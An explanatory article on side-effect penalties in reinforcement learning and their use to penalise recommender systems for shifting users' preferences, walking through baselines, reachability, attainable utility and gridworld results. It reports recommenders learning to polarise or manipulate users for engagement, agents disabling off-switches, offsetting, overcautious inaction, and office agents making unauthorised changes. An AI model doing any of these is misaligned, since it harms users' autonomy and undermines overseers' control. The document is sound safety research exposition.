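# Penalizing changes to people's preferences as side effects of AI systems

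## What does it mean to treat a change of preferences as a side effect?

An impact measure is a penalty that designers add to the score an AI system learns to maximize. The penalty grows with how much the system changes its surroundings, which favors the less disruptive of two ways to do the same job. Early work dealt with physical objects, such as vases and boxes in small simulated rooms. Some researchers have since used the idea to penalize a system for changing what a person wants. Their usual example is the recommender system, the program that picks the next video or post on a platform. The case for such penalties rests mostly on formal arguments and simulations, with only a few experiments on real people.

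### Rewards, policies and the vase

Engineers can build such systems with reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error. At each step the program receives a description of the situation (the state), picks an action and gets a number (the reward). The action also affects the next state. The program picks its actions using a rule called its policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting a little less. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls the wider approach, in which people define an objective and the machine tries to achieve it, the "standard model" of AI.

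Side effects arise from what an objective leaves out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. To use made-up numbers, suppose the robot earns 20 points for delivering the box and loses 1 point per step. The straight path takes 10 steps and goes through the vase, while the detour takes 12. The straight path then earns 10 points and the detour 8, so training favors the straight path. Because hitting the vase loses no points, training would favor the straight path even if it scored only a hundredth of a point more than the detour.

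A designer who thinks of the vase in advance can subtract points for breaking it. But Amodei and colleagues write that the robot might disrupt the room in many other ways, such as shorting out an electrical socket or damaging the walls, and that it may not be feasible to list them all. They also expect unlisted changes to be bad on average, because the current state of things may already reflect what people want.

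A side effect is a change the system causes that its task does not require and its reward does not account for. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, defined it similarly on the podcast AXRP, as an impact on the environment "that's unnecessary for achieving its objective."

### The general form of the penalty

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward at each step as

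total reward = r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, and sₜ₊₁ is the state that follows. The designer has to choose the other three ingredients:

- The **baseline** s′ is the state with which the formula compares the actual one. It can be how things were when the system was switched on, how they would be had it done nothing from the start, or how they would be had it skipped only its latest action.
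- The **deviation measure** d turns the gap between the actual state and the baseline into a number.
- The **weight** β sets how many points of task reward one unit of change costs.

The weight β determines which side effects the robot avoids. Krakovna and colleagues pair the vase with a second example, a robot that has to break eggs to make an omelette. Breaking the eggs is as irreversible as breaking the vase, and the formula doesn't distinguish intended effects from accidents. Suppose that a broken vase and a few broken eggs each count as a distance of 1, so that each incurs a one-time penalty of β. Suppose also that the robot loses 2 points by going around the vase and earns 50 for the omelette. If β is between 2 and 50, the robot goes around the vase but still breaks the eggs. Below 2 it breaks the vase, and above 50 it doesn't make the omelette.

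A flat rule against irreversible changes would forbid making an omelette, because that involves breaking eggs, no matter how valuable the omelette was. This is why Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty to a constraint.

Krakovna doubts that d can measure "change" without any reference to what people care about. On AXRP she cited an example from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, in which a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. People may not mind if the water is ordinary, but the spill matters if the water is special in some way, even though the robot's movement is the same. An impact measure that can distinguish these cases has to contain some information about human preferences. Krakovna was not sure that this leaves impact measures any easier to build than a full account of human values, but she thought a separate low-impact term might be easier for people to inspect.

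### From the vase to a user's tastes

A recommender can be described in the same terms as the robot, with a person in place of the room. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) gives such a description. The state is the current user and their history on the platform, the action is the item recommended, and the reward is the user's feedback. The recommendation also affects the state, and so the user. The user's tastes correspond to the vase because they are a part of the state that the system can change.

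Whether the reward accounts for such a change depends on what platforms reward. According to *Agentic AI* (2026), the large platforms converged on inferring users' preferences mainly from behavior (how long people look at an item, whether they finish it, whether they share or comment). Platforms also measure success by behavior. *SWIM* (2026) reports a week-long test of a new ranking method on the main feed of Kuaishou, a video app with over 400 million daily users. The team judged the method by time in the app, which rose by 0.351%, and seven-day retention, which rose by 0.048%. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) looked for behavior within a Pinterest session that predicts whether people will return. One of its rewards adds up the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow a recommendation, with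 later ones counting less.

None of these quantities measures whether a user who comes back next week still wants the same things. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, call such metrics "preference-change-agnostic". A system that completely overwrote a person's preferences would still score well if the person stayed engaged.

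A user's tastes are at greater risk than the vase, which is in danger only when it is in the robot's way. Breaking the vase gains the robot nothing beyond the steps it saves, whereas a user's tastes help determine every later reward. Carroll and colleagues give two reasons why some tastes lead to more reward than others. A platform may hold more content for some tastes, and a strong liking for one kind of content can produce more engagement than a lukewarm one. When training counts engagement over months, a recommender can therefore gain by using some early recommendations to move the user toward a taste that is easier to satisfy. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, make a similar point that a recommender graded on predicting clicks can improve either by predicting better or by changing its users so that their clicks are easier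 to predict.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the mechanism with a toy example. A system can show a man named Bob conspiracy content, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob currently rates that at −100, but once he is a conspiracy theorist he would rate more of the content at +100 each time. The total scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that step, so it includes −100 once and +100 for every step after that. If doing nothing is worth zero, influencing Bob breaks even after two steps, is 100 points ahead after three and 800 ahead after ten. Bob's original objection is still in the sum, but it is outweighed by later approval that the system itself produced. A system that counted only the next reward would not influence Bob, because that reward is −100.

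That argument is formal, and its numbers were chosen to make the point. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, went further by simulating recommendations of political content. A standard learning algorithm consistently learned to polarize the simulated users with its early recommendations, and then had more success with later recommendations that matched the opinions it had induced. The simulated users were designed to be polarizable, so the result is evidence that ordinary training finds this strategy where it exists, but it doesn't show how well the strategy works on real people.

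Russell has claimed much more. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he writes that click-maximizing algorithms on social media will learn to manipulate people so that their clicks are more predictable, and that this may be contributing to polarization. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, disputes a similar passage in Russell's book *Human Compatible*. Its author accepts that a sophisticated enough system would do this, but doubts that it was already happening, because making people more predictable is hard and any gain from it might be hidden by noise or by the much larger gain from showing people what they already like.

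That seems a fair reply to claims about deployed systems. Carroll and colleagues wrote in their 2022 recommender paper that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice. Wang and colleagues report that full reinforcement learning is still difficult to run on a large platform, which is partly why Pinterest relies on signals from within the session. But Pinterest picks those signals because they predict return visits, so the target is still long-term engagement, which creates the incentive to change users' preferences.

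### What "preference" means here

In most of this work, a preference is a hidden quantity that predicts choices. Carroll and colleagues, in the same recommender paper, describe a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers uₜ and each item as a list x. The item's value to the user is the dot product uₜ · x, and the user picks items of higher value more often. A model has to infer uₜ from what the user clicks.

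This kind of inference can easily go wrong. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students who have each clicked on the same three articles about politics at their university. One is interested in politics, while the other clicked because friends appeared in the cover photos. The recommender can't distinguish the two students until it offers both an article on federal politics.

Even a perfect estimate of u would leave out much of what people ordinarily mean by what they want. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) complains that preferences inferred from behavior lump together impulse purchases, social pressure, addiction and values, with no way to tell them apart. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference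 change*, add "meta-preferences", which are wishes about one's own wishes, and also preferences about how one's preferences change. A person can be content to acquire a taste by learning about something but object to acquiring the same taste through subliminal tricks. Carroll and colleagues concede that their u describes behavior in the moment and is not well suited to capturing long-term preferences.

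The gap matters for any penalty built on u. Consider someone who watches gambling streams every night and wishes she didn't. If a recommender helps her stop, u changes a lot and the penalty can be large. If it weakens her wish to stop while her viewing stays the same, u does not change and the penalty is zero.

Kanwal and Tran reject this framing. They argue that preference change should be a central concern and not an "externality or side effect", because systems that people use every day will inevitably shape what those people want. They have a point, since a robot can walk around a vase, but a recommender has to show something, and whatever it shows may affect the viewer. However, a penalty's weight can leave room for some influence, and its baseline can allow for change that would have happened anyway. The framing therefore depends on finding a defensible baseline for a mind, which is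 harder than for a vase, because a vase stays as it is when nobody touches it.

### A taste that moves by itself

A small example makes the difficulty concrete. Let a user's taste for some kind of video, say true crime, be a single number that starts at 2. Left alone, it rises by 0.5 a week, perhaps because the user's friends keep talking about the subject. Each week the system can add any amount from −1 to +1 through what it recommends:

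taste next week = taste this week + 0.5 + the system's push

| | Start | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action (push of 0) | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Full push every week (+1) | 2 | 3.5 | 5 | 6.5 | 8 |

Suppose each week's engagement equals the user's taste that week. Over four weeks the system collects 2.5 + 3 + 3.5 + 4 = 13 points if it leaves the user alone, and 3.5 + 5 + 6.5 + 8 = 23 if it pushes as hard as it can. Training on the four-week total therefore favors the full push. The 10 extra points come entirely from the change in the user, since nothing in the example makes the videos better.

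## How do impact measures decide which changes a system caused?

In the true-crime example, the user's taste rises by 0.5 a week even if the system does nothing. A penalty should ignore that rise and count only the change the system causes. Impact measures for physical surroundings must make the same distinction, because conveyor belts move and people eat lunch whether or not a robot acts. The baseline is the part of the formula that makes this distinction. Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines in small simulated worlds they built to bring out particular kinds of bad behavior.

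### Comparing with the starting state

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the system starts running. It needs no predictions, since a designer can record that state once and compare later states with it. It works well where the system is the only source of change. There, if a vase was whole at the start and is now broken, the system must have broken it.

It works badly where things other than the agent (the simulated program that does the task) also move. Krakovna and colleagues' Sushi world is a grid with a conveyor belt that carries a dish one square to the right after each of the agent's actions. If the dish reaches the end of the belt, a hungry person eats it. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish.

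Once the person has eaten the sushi, no action can bring it back, and a penalty with this baseline may count that loss against the agent. The agent can avoid this penalty by stepping onto the dish's square, which pushes the dish off the belt and leaves the person hungry. Krakovna and colleagues use the term "interference" for this behavior, in which the agent prevents a change it would not have caused in order to avoid being penalized for it.

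### Comparing with a world where the system did nothing

The inaction baseline replaces the starting state with a prediction of how things would be now if the system had done nothing from the start. The person also eats the sushi in the predicted world, so the agent gains nothing by taking the dish away. "Doing nothing" usually means choosing a null action at every step. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that this differs slightly from never having deployed the system, because the system's mere presence can affect its surroundings.

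This baseline fails in the Vase world. A vase rides on a conveyor belt and breaks if it reaches the end. The agent gets 50 points for taking it off the belt. In the predicted world, nobody takes the vase off, so it breaks, and from then on an intact vase counts as a deviation.

For example, suppose the vase in the predicted world breaks after four steps, and the agent loses 2 points at each of the 16 remaining steps if the real vase is intact. An agent that saves the vase and then stands still loses 32 of its 50 points. If it instead collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt, the vase breaks, the two worlds match again and the penalties stop. Undoing an effect like this is called offsetting. People sometimes want an agent to offset its effects, as when a robot closes a door behind itself, but here offsetting destroys the vase the agent was rewarded for saving.

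### Comparing with one skipped action

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed the stepwise inaction baseline, which is how things would be now if the system had skipped only its latest action. When the agent takes the vase off the belt, it is penalized once for the difference between doing that and leaving the vase there. At the next step, the vase is off the belt whether or not the agent acts, so standing still brings no penalty and the agent has no reason to put the vase back. The agent also has no reason to interfere with the sushi, because the belt carries it along whether or not the agent acts.

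Turner and colleagues also identify the assumption behind each baseline. For the starting state, it is that the world was in good order when the system arrived. For the inaction baseline, it is that processes already under way would have put the world in good order. For the stepwise version, it is that those processes keep adjusting to what the system does, which allows for people reacting to the system.

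A baseline that updates after each action can miss delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt. Right after the action, the vase is whole in both the actual world and the baseline. By the time it breaks, the updated baseline also has the vase on the belt, so the vase breaks in both and the measure never penalizes the agent.

Krakovna and colleagues deal with this by using inaction rollouts, which are simulated futures in which the system does nothing from a given moment on. For each action, the computation runs as follows:

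1. Take the actual state right after the action, with the vase on the belt, and simulate what follows if the system does nothing. The vase breaks two steps later.
2. Take the state that would have resulted had the system skipped the action, with the vase still off the belt, and simulate doing nothing from there. The vase stays whole.
3. Compare the two futures step by step, give later steps less weight, and charge the total to the action.

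Suppose each simulated step has 0.9 times the weight of the one before, and the weights add to 1. The present moment then has a weight of 0.1 and the next step 0.09, which leaves 0.81 for the steps at which the vase is broken in one future and whole in the other. The agent's penalty is therefore 81% of the penalty for smashing the vase immediately.

*Towards a New Impact Measure*, an early post on attainable utility (defined below), applies the same idea to a plan to open a door, walk across the room and sit down. The first comparison is of opening the door and then waiting against waiting throughout. The second is of opening the door, walking and then waiting against opening the door and then waiting. The third adds sitting down in the same way. Each comparison isolates a different action, so the measure penalizes each action once.

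An off-switch example in *Conservative Agency* shows most clearly how much the rollouts matter. The agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within its first two steps. If it doesn't disable the switch at the first step, it can still do so at the second, so a comparison that looks only one step ahead finds hardly any difference. With the discount factor from the paper's experiments (0.996), the penalty for disabling the switch is 1 point, instead of the 250 points that a comparison with actually being off would give. Turner and colleagues therefore compare the two futures at a single later step. This is simple to compute but misses anything that happens after that step, so Krakovna and colleagues add up the differences at all later steps.

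Rollouts require a model that can predict what happens when the system does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues could easily give their agent a perfect model because it acted on a small grid, but this is impossible in almost any other environment.

### Measuring the gap

Two of the deviation measures that Krakovna and colleagues tested rest on reachability, which is how easily the agent can get from state x to state y:

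R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γᵣᴺ that any policy achieves

Here N is the number of steps from x to y, and γᵣ is a number no greater than 1. If γᵣ is 0.99 and the best route takes three steps, reachability is 0.99³, or about 0.97. If there is no route, reachability is 0. Setting γᵣ to 1 gives the undiscounted version, which depends only on whether y can be reached from x.

The unreachability measure asks how hard it is to get from the actual state s back to the baseline state s′:

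unreachability = 1 − R(s; s′)

Any irreversible action brings this to its maximum of 1, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability avoids this by looking at every state z of the world, |S| states in all, and averaging how much harder each has become to reach:

relative reachability = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0)

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate relative reachability with a world that contains two vases and so has four possible states. In the baseline, both vases are intact and all four states are reachable. If the agent breaks one vase, it can no longer reach the state with both intact or the state in which only the other is broken, so relative reachability gives a penalty of 2/4. If it breaks both, it can no longer reach three of the states, and the penalty is 3/4. The unreachability measure gives 1 in both cases.

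Attainable utility, the measure from *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of extra reward functions, |𝓡| in number, which need have nothing to do with the task. For each of them, V(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from state s if it pursued that goal alone:

attainable utility = (1/|𝓡|) · Σ |V(s′) − V(s)|

The idea is that a damaging action usually affects many goals, including ones nobody listed. Turner and colleagues drew 30 reward functions at random for their main experiments and found that as few as five were enough.

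Taking the absolute value penalizes the agent for gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its off-switch can achieve more than one that is off, so if only losses were penalized, disabling the switch would carry no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues add that penalizing gains can also keep an agent from making changes that people would welcome.

These V values describe only what the agent can achieve. *Towards a New Impact Measure* starts from the idea that bad impact is a loss in our ability to achieve our goals, then uses the agent's abilities as a more tractable stand-in. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) lists this focus on the agent as a difference from its own method, which protects the people affected. Attainable utility does not penalize a change that harms someone but leaves the agent's options as they were.

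### What the gridworld experiments found

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of baseline and measure in three worlds: Sushi, Vase and Box. In the Box world, a box blocks the way to the goal. To take the shortest route, the agent has to push the box into a corner, where it stays permanently. The agent can also take a slightly longer route by pushing the box sideways, which leaves it movable.

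The agent was a tabular Q-learner, which stores an estimate of the reward from each action in each state and updates these estimates as it learns. It trained for 10,000 episodes, with no random exploration in the last 1,000. A score hidden from the agent recorded whether it did the task safely, with 1 for the desired behavior and 0 for the bad one. The table lists the worlds in which each combination failed.

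| Measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Box | Box; also Vase if discounted | Box |
| Relative reachability | Sushi | Vase, except when undiscounted and counting only losses | none |
| Attainable utility | Sushi | Vase (the version counting only losses passed some of the time) | none |

Without any penalty, the agent scored 0.8 in Sushi, 0.98 in Vase and 0 in Box, so only Box contains a side effect that the penalty has to prevent. Sushi and Vase test for harm that the penalty itself causes. With a badly chosen baseline, an agent that had scored well without a penalty dropped to 0.

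Two of the passes are less impressive than they seem. Unreachability with the starting-state baseline passes in Sushi only because the agent can't return to the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is always 1 and doesn't affect the choice. Undiscounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline avoids offsetting because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and so incurs no penalty, which leaves nothing to offset. It would also ignore any other change that the agent could reverse.

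In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues ran a similar test in five worlds, changing one design choice at a time. With the starting-state baseline, the agent blocked a pallet that was on its way to a person. With the inaction baseline, it put the vase back on the belt. Full attainable utility preservation, which uses stepwise inaction, rollouts and absolute differences, was the only version that behaved correctly in all five worlds. An agent penalized only for losses in attainable utility disabled its off-switch, as did one without rollouts.

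The two papers disagree on one result. Krakovna and colleagues found that agents with the starting-state baseline left the off-switch alone under every penalty, while in *Conservative Agency* the starting-state agent disabled it unless the penalty was very heavy. Their other results agree well, and because two groups wrote the code separately, the shared pattern is probably not an accident of one implementation.

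The results are still a best case, because Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of the weight β for each penalty and kept the one with the highest hidden score. A real-world designer wouldn't have that score. The worlds are also tiny, and each isolates one failure. The results are good evidence that interference and offsetting come from the baseline, but weak evidence that a penalty with no failures in the table would be safe elsewhere. Krakovna and colleagues say there may be bad incentives they haven't thought of.

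### Larger worlds and the problem of the weight

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applies attainable utility to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. Patterns of living cells grow and die on a grid by fixed rules, and the agent can disturb them just by coming near. The agent earns points for tasks such as creating gray cells in marked areas, while green cells are not part of the task. The side-effect score is itself a comparison with inaction, since it measures how the green cells at the end differ from how they would have looked if the world had evolved on its own.

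In the task where new cells appear at random, the penalized agent earned 111% of the reward of an otherwise similar agent without a penalty and caused 39% of the side effects. In a task about removing red cells, where nothing changes by itself, it cut side effects by only a quarter. A simpler penalty on the distance from the starting state reduced side effects much more in that task. But when new cells appeared at random, the agent with the simpler penalty wandered about and usually earned nothing, which is the same weakness the starting-state baseline has in much smaller worlds.

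When Turner and colleagues raised the weight of the penalty far enough, their SafeLife agent stopped moving. *RLVP* (2026), on training agents that act in the real world, calls this the "inaction trap", where the best policy under a penalty alone is to do nothing. Lindner and colleagues explain why a good weight may not exist. In environments that are sensitive to small disturbances, even an ordinary action makes the world very different from how it would have been otherwise. A heavy penalty then stops the agent from acting, and one light enough to let it act may also allow real damage.

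Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give up on finding a fixed weight and adjust it while the system runs. Several overseers, which can be smaller language models, give each possible action a score. The penalty adds up how far each score is from the score of a cautious baseline action. The system takes the action with the highest usefulness minus λ times the penalty, and after every step the weight changes:

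new λ = old λ + η · (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the step did harm and 0 if it didn't, α is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments to λ. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.1, a harmful step raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.01, so the changes balance at the target rate of one harmful step in ten. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss ends up at or below α, whatever situations the system meets, if the baseline action is harmless and someone observes the loss.

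In a gridworld where animals are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter, an agent with the adjustable weight earned a total reward of 70, while one with a fixed weight earned 62 at nearly the same rate of harmful steps (22.9% against 22.5%). In a sample winter run, the agent with the fixed weight stood still for up to 33 steps in a row and visited 19 cells, while the agent with the adjustable weight visited 36 and did more harm. Language models playing text adventures gave similar results. In one game, with a target of 10%, ethical violations fell from 30% to 8.2% and the model kept 76% of the reward. Results were also close to the targets in a test with a coding agent that was sometimes told to misbehave.

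The method changes the job of the baseline, though. The text games have no null action, so Overman and Bayati use the option with the fewest violations. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) had insisted on the opposite. There the baseline stands for what happens by default, good or bad, because its job is to filter out whatever the agent did not cause. The paper proves that in a deterministic world this filter removes any reason to interfere, and it leaves the choice of default to later work. A baseline that stands for caution does no such filtering. It measures how far the system departs from the safest option, which is useful for oversight but no longer answers the question of who caused what. (Whether doing nothing is safe is a separate matter.)

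### Other work from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still compare an action with a single alternative. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which treats the actions of AI agents as risks to price, defines an action as having side effects if it changes the likely state of some outside system compared with a null action, and the agent can't freely undo that change at once. Under this definition, sending an email has side effects but internal reasoning doesn't. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a weighted rate of harm relative to a reference action, which the designer can fix in advance or take from an existing policy.

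*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends the attainable utility penalty to an agent that can't observe the whole state of the world. The penalty ranks fourth of five objectives, below deference to people and above the task, and the paper supports it with proofs alone. In the one-step version, doing nothing leaves the world unchanged, so the penalty in effect measures change from the moment before the action. In a world that changes by itself, it would therefore count natural changes too.

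A penalty can also block a change that people want very much. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) simulated an agent that can smash water vats, some with a person trapped inside. In one layout, the vat with the person stood on the shortest path to the agent's goal. An agent that pursued only its goal smashed the vat, freeing the person, in 98.7% of episodes. Adding a side-effect penalty cut the rescue rate to 0.3%. Adding a second term that rewards improvements in the other person's situation raised it to 99.8%.

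Some researchers have dropped the baseline for language models that handle office work. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) penalized agents directly for doing favors that harm an absent team. The share of harmful outcomes among risky favors fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, partly because the agents did fewer favors of any kind. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. It specified which changes the user had authorized in each task and counted any other change as collateral damage, which occurred in 15.2% of runs. For instance, a model answered a customer's email as asked but also commented on a linked ticket.

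Such a list removes the need to predict what would have happened without the system. This is feasible for emails and tickets, because people can specify in advance which records may change. It is hard to see how to write such a list for a person's tastes, which change for many reasons that nobody authorizes, so a penalty on preference shifts still needs a baseline.

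## How does a penalty on preference shifts work?

A penalty on preference shifts needs a baseline and estimates of the preferences it protects, which can't be observed directly. Carroll and colleagues' 2022 paper on recommender systems provides both. Their slides divide the method into monitoring (estimating how a recommender would shift preferences), quantifying (flagging the shifts that look unwanted) and optimizing (training a recommender to avoid them). Their example is a group of readers whose preferences may move toward sensationalized news or toward dry journalism, depending on which recommender they use.

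### Inferring tastes from clicks

The method starts from a log of past sessions. At each step, the log records the slate (the list of items on offer) and the item the user picked, but not the user's tastes.

To infer them, Carroll and colleagues assume that they know the choice rule, the formula that turns tastes into picks. In their experiments it is

probability of picking x ∝ (share of x in the slate) · exp(β · (x · u))

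Here x · u is the item's value to the user, as before, and β sets how consistently the user picks what they like. (This β is not the penalty weight of the same name.) Suppose a slate holds equal amounts of two items, one worth 1 to the user and the other worth 0. With β = 1 the user picks the better item 73% of the time, and with β = 4 they pick it 98% of the time.

The user model is a very small transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. It takes the user's slates and picks so far and outputs a probability distribution over the user's tastes at the next step. The choice rule combines this distribution with the next slate to give each item a probability, and training adjusts the network to make the picks in the log more probable. The network never receives the true tastes, so it can only do well by finding tastes that explain the picks. Because tastes change during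 a session, it also has to learn how slates change them.

A wrong choice rule would distort all of this. For example, the user above picks the better item 73% of the time because their β is 1. A designer who assumes β is 4 would conclude that the better item is worth only 0.25 more than the other, when the real difference is 1.

Carroll and colleagues defend the assumption as almost unavoidable. Some algorithms learn a choice rule and the changes in taste together, but they require a person's internal state to change linearly and have a known number of dimensions, and neither condition is likely to hold for real people. Earlier simulations of preference shifts assumed more, since their designers specified the whole process by which tastes change. Designers also get some warning of a bad rule, because it tends to predict picks poorly and a platform can check the predictions against its logs.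 Even a correct rule leaves some doubt about a person's tastes, since different tastes can produce the same picks, but Carroll and colleagues did not find this to be a problem in their experiments.

### Simulating a recommender before release

The trained user model can predict what a new recommender would do to people who have never used it. For one user, the simulation runs as follows:

1. The new recommender chooses a slate, based on the user's history.
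2. The user model estimates the user's current tastes from the same history and gives each item in the slate a probability.
3. The program draws one item at random according to those probabilities and treats it as the user's pick.
4. The program adds the slate and the pick to the history and returns to the first step.

Running this many times and averaging the results gives a forecast of the user's tastes at each later step. The forecast's accuracy depends on how well the model handles histories that the old recommenders never produced. Carroll and colleagues hope that a platform's logs come from many different recommenders, so that such histories would differ less from those in the logs.

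The platform's existing recommender may already have changed the user's preferences, and a forecast that starts today would miss that change. Carroll and colleagues therefore train two further models. The first estimates a user's initial preferences from their later choices. The second uses that estimate to predict how those preferences would have developed if a different recommender had been used from the first session.

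Nobody can observe what would have happened with a different recommender, so the second model has no correct answers to learn from. Carroll and colleagues train it to reproduce the user's real picks from the estimated starting tastes, and then run it with another recommender's slates. In their tests, this was the least accurate of the three kinds of estimate. The penalty depends on it because the penalty compares each user with a version of the same user who had a different history.

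### Safe shifts

The simulation shows how a recommender would change people's preferences, but not whether the change is bad. Carroll and colleagues choose a few ways for preferences to develop that they trust not to be especially harmful, call these "safe shifts", and flag whatever departs from them. This lets them avoid defining bad shifts. An earlier version of the work, *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), used the term "safe policy" for a recommender whose effects define which shifts are trusted.

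They propose two safe shifts:

- **Initial preferences.** The user's tastes stay as they were at the start. Carroll and colleagues call this "very crude", since people change their minds all the time.
- **Natural preference shifts.** The user's tastes develop as they would under a recommender that picks items at random.

The second, random slates, is a stand-in for something no one can measure. Carroll and colleagues would like to know how a person's tastes would develop if the person could see and process all the content there is, without a recommender choosing a small part of it. Random slates remove the recommender's choices, but a random feed may not resemble life without a recommender.

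In the terms used for physical side effects, initial preferences are a starting-state baseline. Natural preferences are close to an inaction baseline, except that the system shows random slates instead of doing nothing.

The list of safe shifts is deliberately incomplete, so the penalty will also discourage some harmless changes. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) calls the reasoning "promising" but the execution "lacking", because some users like how a recommender changes them and neither safe shift accounts for what users think of their own changes.

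### From a distance to an objective

To compare a recommender's effect with a safe shift, Carroll and colleagues look at the items that the user picks under that recommender. They value each item twice, once by the tastes the user now has and once by the tastes the user would have had under the safe shift. The distance is the expected difference, added up over all steps:

D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

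The same item xₜ appears in both terms. D is large when a user enjoys things that their other self would not have enjoyed. (It can also be negative, which is odd for a distance.)

Three totals make the rest of the derivation easier to follow. All of them add up the value of the items that users pick under the new recommender, and they differ only in whose tastes set the value:

- Current = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ], by the tastes the user has at that step
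- Initial = Σₜ E[xₜ · u₀], by the tastes the user started with
- Natural = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜʳⁿᵈ], by the tastes the user would have had under a random recommender

Current is the ordinary engagement that a platform might maximize. The distance from initial preferences is Current − Initial, and the distance from natural preferences is Current − Natural. The penalized objective subtracts both from engagement, with weights ν₁ and ν₂:

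objective = Current − ν₁ · (Current − Initial) − ν₂ · (Current − Natural)

Collecting the terms gives

objective = (1 − ν₁ − ν₂) · Current + ν₁ · Initial + ν₂ · Natural

So the penalty turns into a weighted sum of three engagement scores. With both weights at 1/3, each score counts equally, which is the setting that Carroll and colleagues used. They describe the sum as hedging their bets about what a shift in preferences is worth. (The pseudocode in their appendix adds D to the reward instead of subtracting it, which must be a misprint, since the derivation beside it has the minus sign.)

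The weights have to add up to less than 1. At exactly 1, the objective no longer depends on the user's current tastes, and above 1, the recommender scores higher when users dislike what they pick.

In the rearranged form, Initial and Natural depend on which items the user picks and on two sets of tastes that the recommender can't affect. The tastes that the user ends up with appear only in Current, where they count in the recommender's favor if they raise engagement. The penalty therefore scores the items rather than the tastes, so it discourages a shift in taste only when the shift leads the user to pick items that would have less value under the tastes from the safe shifts.

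In the true-crime example, it fails completely. Suppose the user watches one true-crime video a week whatever the recommender does, and the video's value equals the user's taste for the genre. Over four weeks the scores are:

| | Current | Initial | Natural | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No push | 13 | 8 | 13 | 34 |
| Full push every week | 23 | 8 | 13 | 44 |

The user watches the same videos in both rows, so Initial and Natural are also the same in both. With weights of 1/3, the penalty takes 8.3 points from the recommender that pushes and 1.7 from the one that doesn't. The recommender that pushes still scores higher, 14.7 to 11.3, because it earns 10 more points of engagement. Heavier weights shrink the lead, but it disappears only when the weights add up to 1.

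### Simulated users on a circle

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because they couldn't check its estimates against real users' actual tastes. Each taste and each item is a direction on a circle, from 0 to 360 degrees. An item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's taste, which is 1 if they match, 0 at a right angle and −1 if they are opposite. The available content is spread evenly around the circle, and all users start with tastes near 130 degrees.

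The simulated users' tastes change by a rule adapted from an economic theory by B. Douglas Bernheim and colleagues, in which people partly choose their own preferences. Each user expects future slates to resemble the most common items in the current one. The user then tends to adopt tastes that such slates would satisfy, while still giving considerable weight to their current tastes. As a result, a user who sees mostly one kind of content gradually comes to like it.

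Carroll and colleagues also gave the recommender an incentive to exploit this. They varied β, the consistency of a user's picks, around the circle, with a peak of 1 at 80 degrees and a higher peak of 4 at 270 degrees. Users with more consistent picks give more engagement. With the two-item slate described earlier, a user at 80 degrees would yield an average of 0.73 points per step, compared with 0.98 for a user at 270 degrees. Both peaks attract users' tastes, but under a random recommender most users drift to 80 degrees, the nearer peak. To get more engagement, a recommender has to move them toward 270 degrees instead.

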